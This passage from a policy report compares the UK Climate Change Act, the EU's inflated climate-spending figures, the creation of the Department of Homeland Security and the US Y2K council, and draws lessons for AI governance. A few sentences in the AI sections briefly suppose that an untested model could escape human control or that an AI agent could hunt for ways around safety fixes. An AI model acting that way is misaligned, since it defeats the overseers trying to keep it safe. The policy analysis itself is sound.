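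The case that the Act cut emissions is strongest in electricity, which accounted for almost half of the national fall since 2008. Fankhauser and colleagues call the Act a major driver of the change in that sector. That is plausible, because governments subsidised renewables and taxed coal with the long-term target in mind, but they might have done some of that anyway. If the Act caused half of the fall in electricity emissions, that alone would explain nearly a quarter of the national fall. If it caused a tenth, the share would be about 5 per cent. Interviews can't settle which is closer, and nobody can observe what would have happened in Britain without the Act.

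Progress was much slower in transport, buildings and farming. One explanation is that a single energy department was responsible for electricity, whereas transport and farming belonged to ministries with other goals. That would suggest that climate policy succeeded mostly where it was an ordinary sector. Home heating fits this explanation less well, because the energy department runs the grants for heat pumps, yet their growth in homes slowed from 56 per cent in 2024 to 7 per cent in 2025. Heating is harder to change than electricity because it means replacing millions of boilers rather than a few dozen coal plants.

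### The EU's 20 per cent

EU leaders decided in 2013 that at least 20 per cent of the Union's 2014 to 2020 budget would go to climate action. The spending was supposed to come from farm subsidies, regional aid, research and transport programmes rather than one large climate fund, which makes this one of the biggest attempts at mainstreaming anywhere.

Officials counted all of a programme or project's spending as climate spending if they expected it to contribute significantly to climate goals, 40 per cent if they expected a moderate contribution, and none otherwise. In 2021 the Commission announced that it had spent €216 billion this way, or 20.1 per cent of the budget. That implies a total budget of about €1,075 billion and a target of about €215 billion, which the Commission beat by roughly €1 billion.

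The EU's auditors did not believe it. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) applied the same three weights more carefully and found at least €72 billion too much. Taking this away leaves 216 − 72 = €144 billion, and 144 ÷ 1,075 is about 13 per cent. A third of the reported climate spending had disappeared. Most of the correction came from a few large items:

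| Spending | Commission's figure (€ billion) | Likely overstatement (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payments to farmers, apart from "greening" | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Farming in areas with natural constraints | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Village services and local development | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Environmental and climate measures on farms | 15.7 | 9.4 |
| Railways | 15.3 | 9.2 |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 4.5 |
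| Electricity connections | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| **Total of these items** | **86.5** | **70.0** |

The first row shows how the labels worked. Farmers who broke certain rules, some of which protect the soil, could lose part of their payments. The Commission treated a 20 per cent penalty as the share of the payments that served those rules. It gave that share a weight of 40 per cent, so 8 per cent of the payments counted as climate spending. Actual penalties were far smaller, and farmers often received only a warning. For railways, the Commission counted all the spending under one programme but only 40 per cent for similar projects under another. Using the lower weight removes 60 per cent of €15.3 billion, or €9.2 billion.

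Reported climate spending sometimes rose retrospectively. The European Commission reassessed a programme of transport and energy projects using weights designed for the next budget, which raised the programme's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion even though the projects had not changed.

The auditors' figure of 13 per cent may be too high. They accepted €28 billion of "greening" payments because the payments complied with the method, but they also cited an evaluation that found the effect on emissions "highly uncertain, but probably low". If those payments were not counted as climate spending, the share would be €116 billion out of €1,075 billion, or about 11 per cent. The method also left out any harm that spending did to the climate. Modelling suggests that EU farm emissions would be 2.5 to 4.2 per cent lower without direct payments, although farms outside the EU would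 then emit more. Of the 17 projects for village services that auditors examined, ten were for local roads and only two had any link to the climate.

For 2021 to 2027 the EU raised its target to 30 per cent and set a separate target of 37 per cent for its main pandemic recovery fund. The Commission improved some of the weights, but the auditors found that most of the old problems remained. They also saw no clear link between some recovery payments and climate goals.

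### Why the limit worked better than the label

By 2019 the EU had cut its emissions to 24 per cent below the 1990 level, more than the 20 per cent it had promised for 2020. Its emissions trading system probably contributed more than the spending target did, because the system caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry in tonnes and lowers the cap every year. Farming accounted for half of the reported climate spending, but farm emissions had not fallen since 2010.

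A ministry can meet a spending target by relabelling its existing work. For example, a government might order a health ministry with a budget of 1,000 million to spend 3 per cent of it, or 30 million, on preparing for AI. If the ministry already spends 75 million on computer security and the rules let it count 40 per cent of that, it meets the target without doing anything new.

Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to relabel, but it is possible. British carbon budgets don't count emissions from making imported goods, so closing a steelworks improves the figures even if its customers then buy steel from a dirtier plant abroad.

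In Britain's system, an independent body also reports every year, early enough for ministers to change course. The EU's auditors were just as independent, and in 2016 they warned that the 20 per cent target was at serious risk. They asked for a system to monitor what the money achieved, but the Commission refused because of the paperwork it would create for national governments. The auditors published their full correction only after the budget period had ended. Independent reporting evidently helps most when the law requires the government to respond and the government can't redefine the figure. Blair's voluntary target had a number and a date, but no independent body reported regularly and publicly on the ministries that ignored it.

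### Where AI differs from carbon

Diski and Collington liken AI to climate change because both run through the whole economy and involve powerful companies. The comparison is weakest on measurement, which is the Climate Change Act's greatest strength. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a lorry or a power station, so parliament can set one limit and add up every ministry's contribution. AI risk has no common unit, and nobody knows how many biased hiring programs would equal one model that helps someone make a pathogen.

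An independent body, such as the auditor Policy Exchange proposed, could still report on how well prepared the government is, but this would not measure the danger itself. If experts test nine out of ten frontier models before release, the government scores 90 per cent, even though the untested model may be the one that escapes human control.

Timing is the other problem. Parliament can sensibly set a carbon budget for 2038 because power stations and boilers last for decades and officials can project their emissions fairly well. Forecasters have badly misjudged AI even 18 months ahead. An AI target set 12 years ahead would probably cover systems that no longer existed, and an annual report could be several generations of models out of date. A country that exceeds its carbon budget by 1 per cent can make up for it later, because the harm depends on total emissions over many years, but it may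 be unable to recover from a serious loss of control over AI.

AI is easier to regulate than carbon emissions in one respect. Emissions come from millions of cars, farms and boilers, so cutting them depends on many ministries, whereas inspectors could deal directly with the few companies that build frontier models.

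## What homeland security and the year 2000 computer problem show about merged departments and temporary councils

Britain's climate law set a limit on emissions and left the ministries to meet it. The United States has tried two other approaches to problems that affected the whole government. In 1998 President Clinton set up a tiny council to get the country's computers ready for the year 2000, and it closed three months after the date passed. In 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress merged existing agencies into a permanent Department of Homeland Security.

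### Twenty-two organisations in one department

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took in parts of 22 organisations, most of them on 1 March 2003. It started with roughly 180,000 staff and a budget of nearly $40 billion. Its discretionary budget, the part Congress sets each year, is now about $60 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

The merger had a clear advantage at the border. Customs inspectors had worked for the Treasury, immigration inspectors for the Justice Department, and plant and animal inspectors for the Agriculture Department, often at the same crossing. One secretary could now settle their disputes and train them together.

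But counter-terrorism was too broad for one department. The FBI and the CIA stayed outside DHS. President Bush also gave prevention work to the agriculture, health and interior departments and to more than twenty other federal bodies, according to *Beyond the HSC/NSC Merger*. So even with a very large new department, he needed a Homeland Security Council in the White House to coordinate them all.

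Congress reorganised the agencies but not its own committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that DHS leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees, and recommended a single main point of oversight. According to *Turf Wars* (O'Hara, 2019), this was the only one of the commission's 41 recommendations that Congress and the government did not act on. By 2014 the number had risen to 92, according to The Daily Signal's *Excessive Oversight Harms U.S. Homeland Security* (2014). Agreements in 2017 and 2021 to coordinate the committees' work did not reduce the number much, since Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* still counts more than 90.

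According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Congress left the old jurisdictions in place because it was in a hurry to create the department. The Daily Signal reports that the committees then refused to give up their power, and that Congress never reauthorised the whole department in the department's first 15 years. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said four secretaries from both parties had named Congress as their biggest problem in fighting terrorism. Secretaries tend to prefer less scrutiny, and a department that can detain people needs plenty of it. But 90 committees can make contradictory demands, and none of them has to compare the department's work on airports with its work on floods. The Atlantic Council (2020) proposed giving one committee in each chamber authority over the whole department. An American AI department built from parts of the Commerce,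 Energy and Defense Departments would probably inherit those departments' committees too.

A merger also ties unrelated services to one budget. DHS funding lapsed for at least 32 days in the present Congress, according to *Homeland Security* by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Because a single bill normally funds border officers, airport screeners and disaster relief, a dispute over one can delay money for the others.

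In *Constructing Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientists May, Jochim and Sapotichne called the new policy regime "anemic". Homeland security had enormous public attention and its own department, but the fields involved lacked a shared purpose, institutions strong enough to direct them all and a common base of supporters. *Changing Homeland Security* lists seven defensible definitions of the term, including the prevention of terrorism, preparation for all hazards and a branch of national security. The definition an official accepts can affect what they buy, such as bomb detectors to prevent terrorism or boats to prepare for floods. The term "AI safety" could cause the same problem in an AI department, because it can mean anything from making medical software accurate to preventing AI from seizing control.

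### Whether terrorism crowded out floods

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster relief, was independent until it joined DHS. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, flooding most of New Orleans and killing more than a thousand people. Federal help was late and disorganised, and many critics blamed DHS's focus on terrorism.

Official inquiries partly support them. A month before Hurricane Katrina, GAO reported that almost three of every four dollars in DHS grants for police, fire and other emergency services went to programmes explicitly about terrorism. Of the 15 disaster scenarios that federal officials used for national planning, 12 were attacks. The Senate homeland security committee's 2006 report on Katrina found that DHS had weakened FEMA's relations with state and local officials by moving some preparedness grants out of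 FEMA. The department's own inspector general concluded that preparation for terrorism had overshadowed preparation for natural hazards.

The same Senate report is also the best evidence that the merger was not the only cause. It found that FEMA had never been able to handle a catastrophe of Katrina's size, even as an independent agency. Officials were also still preparing for hurricanes. In July 2004 FEMA ran an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which a storm flooded New Orleans, but planners had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina struck. A House committee found failures at every level of government, including a late order to evacuate the city. Some of the money for terrorism would also have helped in a flood. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities DHS wanted emergency services to have were useful in both attacks and natural disasters.

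The new priority therefore displaced some preparation for natural disasters, mainly by moving grants and the relationships that depended on them. Nobody can say how many people a better-supported FEMA would have saved. In 2006 Congress partly undid the merger by returning most preparedness work to FEMA and making its head the president's principal adviser on emergency management. But problems persisted, and in February 2025 GAO put federal disaster assistance on its list of high-risk government activities, citing the government's fragmented approach.

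### A fault with a known date

In the 1950s and 1960s programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, such as 66 for 1966. Governments and companies kept building on that software for decades. In 2000 many systems would read 00 as 1900. A person born in 1935 would turn 65 that year, but a program that subtracted 35 from 00 would get an age of minus 35 and might not pay their pension.

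Programmers could rewrite every year with four digits or use a cheaper method called windowing, which assigns two-digit years below a chosen pivot to the 2000s and the rest to the 1900s. With a pivot of 30, a program reads 29 as 2029 and 35 as 1935. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, warned that systems with different pivots could still misread each other's dates. If an employer's pivot was 30 and its pension fund's was 40, the fund's system would read a 1935 birth year as 2035. Each owner could repair its own system, but somebody had to get the owners to test the connections.

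The repair was simple, but there was an enormous amount of it. The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, had more than 50 million lines of code to check. It started in 1989 because it had to calculate benefits years ahead, but most of the government started much later.

### John Koskinen's borrowed authority

Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion on 4 February 1998. Its chair, John Koskinen, had been a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. According to Government Executive (1998), he planned to have a staff of two professionals and one assistant, and his office would not repair anything itself.

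Koskinen's authority came from Clinton's order, the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), which required agency heads to give the problem their highest priority and to send the council someone senior enough to commit staff and money. Koskinen could identify the resources he needed from agencies, and he and the head of OMB reported to the president at least every three months. An agency that ignored him therefore risked a complaint to both the president and OMB, which drew up its budget.

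None of this gave him power over companies or independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve. He asked the regulators to join, and they agreed. In Koskinen (2020), his account of the lessons he drew, he recalls that the council spent an afternoon listing parts of the economy whose failure would cause serious trouble, and found 25. It formed a working group for each that paired a federal agency with the industry's associations. The Energy Department, for example, worked with the body that oversees the reliability of the electricity grid.

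Companies were at first afraid to share information about the year 2000 problem because their lawyers warned that sharing it with competitors could break antitrust law, and that a customer might sue over an honest mistake. In October 1998 Congress passed a law limiting both risks, and telephone and electricity companies became more willing to share what they had learned. AI developers now have similar worries about discussing safety, although their cooperation might include agreeing to hold back a product, not just exchanging repair methods.

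### How the council knew who was behind

OMB had made the main agencies report every quarter since May 1997. It sorted them into three tiers, and in the summer of 1998 the bottom tier contained six agencies, including the Defense Department. Koskinen then attended the monthly management meetings of all six, as he explained in the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998). He also advised governors and company presidents to ask about the work at every senior meeting, because this would show their staff that they cared even if they did not understand the software.

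A House subcommittee graded the agencies on public report cards, and auditors checked the agencies' claims. The Defense Department's inspector general and the armed forces' auditors wrote more than 200 reports. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the share of critical federal systems that were ready rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent in December 1999. The council was not responsible for all of that increase, since some agencies started work years before it existed. The figure also depended on which systems agencies called critical, and the subcommittee's chairman warned that thousands of failures in the remaining systems could be catastrophic too.

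Koskinen made sure that year 2000 work displaced other work. Congress postponed parts of a tax reform because the tax authority needed its programmers for year 2000 repairs. The agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older Americans, delayed new payment rules, and the aviation authority put off upgrades. But everyone knew roughly when the programmers would be free again, whereas FEMA had no date for getting its grants back.

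The federal government's estimate of what its year 2000 work would cost rose from under $3 billion to $5 billion by July 1998, and to $8.38 billion in the Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). Congress had provided a $3.35 billion emergency fund, which helped agencies pay for problems they discovered late. The Commerce Department estimated the total cost to American government and business at about $100 billion.

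Over the New Year, between 175 and 200 people, mostly borrowed from agencies and contractors, staffed the council's information centre. The council stayed open to watch for errors on 29 February, because some programs might not recognise 2000 as a leap year. It closed at the end of March (Nextgov, *President's Y2K council disbands*, 2000).

GAO soon complained that the government had not kept up such focused leadership for computer security and other technology problems. It wanted a permanent chief information officer for the whole government, while OMB preferred to lead the work itself. In 2002 Congress created an office inside OMB with most of the duties GAO wanted. The temporary council thus gained a small permanent successor, but only after more than two years and with a broader job than Koskinen's single task.

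### Disaster averted or money wasted

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A spy satellite system failed for up to three days, wind-shear warnings stopped at eight sites for about two hours, and doctors and hospitals submitted about 50,000 Medicare claims dated 1900 or 2099. Koskinen argued in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the repairs had prevented much worse failures. If work had stopped two years earlier, he said, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 per cent of its systems would have stopped without repairs. Koskinen had an interest in defending the work, but large banks and power companies, which had spent their own money on repairs, also told him it was necessary.

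In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent preparing for the year 2000 problem was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither suffered serious failures. Millions of small American businesses also got through without much preparation. Quiggin believes that, except in the case of a few critical systems, most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke.

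Quiggin also argues that governments could have known this by mid-1999. Gartner, a consultancy, expected 35 per cent of failures to occur in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, and 65 per cent, or about twice as many, to occur later. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so on that ratio the best forecast was that none would fail later either. But many of the most important systems had already been repaired by then, so their record could not show what would have happened without repairs.

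Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, answered the point about Italy and Spain. He ran Taskforce 2000, a British group that had advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany over the New Year, so its forecasts had been poor. He replied that large companies in those countries had done the work even where governments were quiet, and that latecomers had learned from the countries that went first. American experts, for example, spent about a year testing elevators before finding that they had no problem, so nobody else needed to test them. Guenier compared the spending to fire insurance, which is not wasted if the house doesn't burn down. He admitted, though, that such a good result did not fit the usual record of large computer projects.

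International comparisons cannot settle how much spending was too much, because nobody knows what the world spent. Koskinen put it at about $200 billion, half of it American. The United States had a quarter of the world's computers, so on his figures it spent three times as much per computer as everyone else, which helps his critics. A *Newsweek* journalist put the world total at $500 billion, which would mean Americans spent only three-quarters as much per computer as other countries.

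Koskinen and Quiggin are both right about some of the spending, because repairing in advance was worthwhile for some systems and not for others. Suppose a shop can repair its invoicing program in advance for $10,000. If it waits, there is a one-in-five chance of a failure costing $15,000, so waiting costs $3,000 on average and is the better choice. Now suppose a bank can repair its payment system for $10 million, and that without repair there is a 60 per cent chance of a failure costing $200 million. Waiting would cost it $120 million on average, so it should repair the system in advance. The hard part was working out before 2000 which systems were worth repairing.

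People also had reasons to overspend. A manager who left a system alone would take the blame if it failed and get little credit if it didn't, and American juries tend to punish companies that ignored a known risk. Quiggin suggests paying somebody to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did with a "devil's advocate" when it considered new saints. That would suit AI policy too, because an office set up to deal with an emergency has little reason to report that the emergency is smaller than it thought.

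### Why three staff were enough, and why AI is harder

Koskinen needed so few people because thousands of organisations already had the means and the motive to do the work. Experts agreed on the fault, owners could repair their own systems, and nobody profited from leaving two-digit dates in place. The deadline was fixed, so ministers and chief executives could not put the work off for another year. Owners could test a repair by setting the system's clock forward, so the council could report the percentage of systems that were ready.

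Transformative AI as a whole has none of the advantages that the year 2000 problem had. Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when it might arrive. Experts have not agreed on a repair that a council could tell developers to make. A hospital that finds a dangerous fault in a general-purpose model usually cannot correct it, and the developer, which could, may lose customers if it pauses to do so. Any percentage of models classed as "safe" would be less meaningful than the 99.9 per cent figure for year 2000 readiness was in 1999.

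OMB told GAO that the year 2000 problem was finite and had a fixed deadline, while computer security involved a rapidly changing threat and needed long-term research. Unlike the date problem, computer security involves hackers who look for ways around repairs, and an AI agent might do the same. Britain's AI Taskforce has a chair who reports directly to the prime minister, much as Koskinen reported to the president, but there is no date on which anyone could declare its job finished.

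Some tasks within AI policy resemble Koskinen's. Apart from having no fixed date, the move to newer cryptographic standards is similar, because the repair is known and officials can count how many systems have switched.

Compiling a list of the AI models each agency depends on would also suit a temporary council. Koskinen found that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computer systems until the year 2000 problem made one necessary. A council with a few staff could give agencies a year to record their models and suppliers, publish the names of agencies that missed the deadline, and then close.
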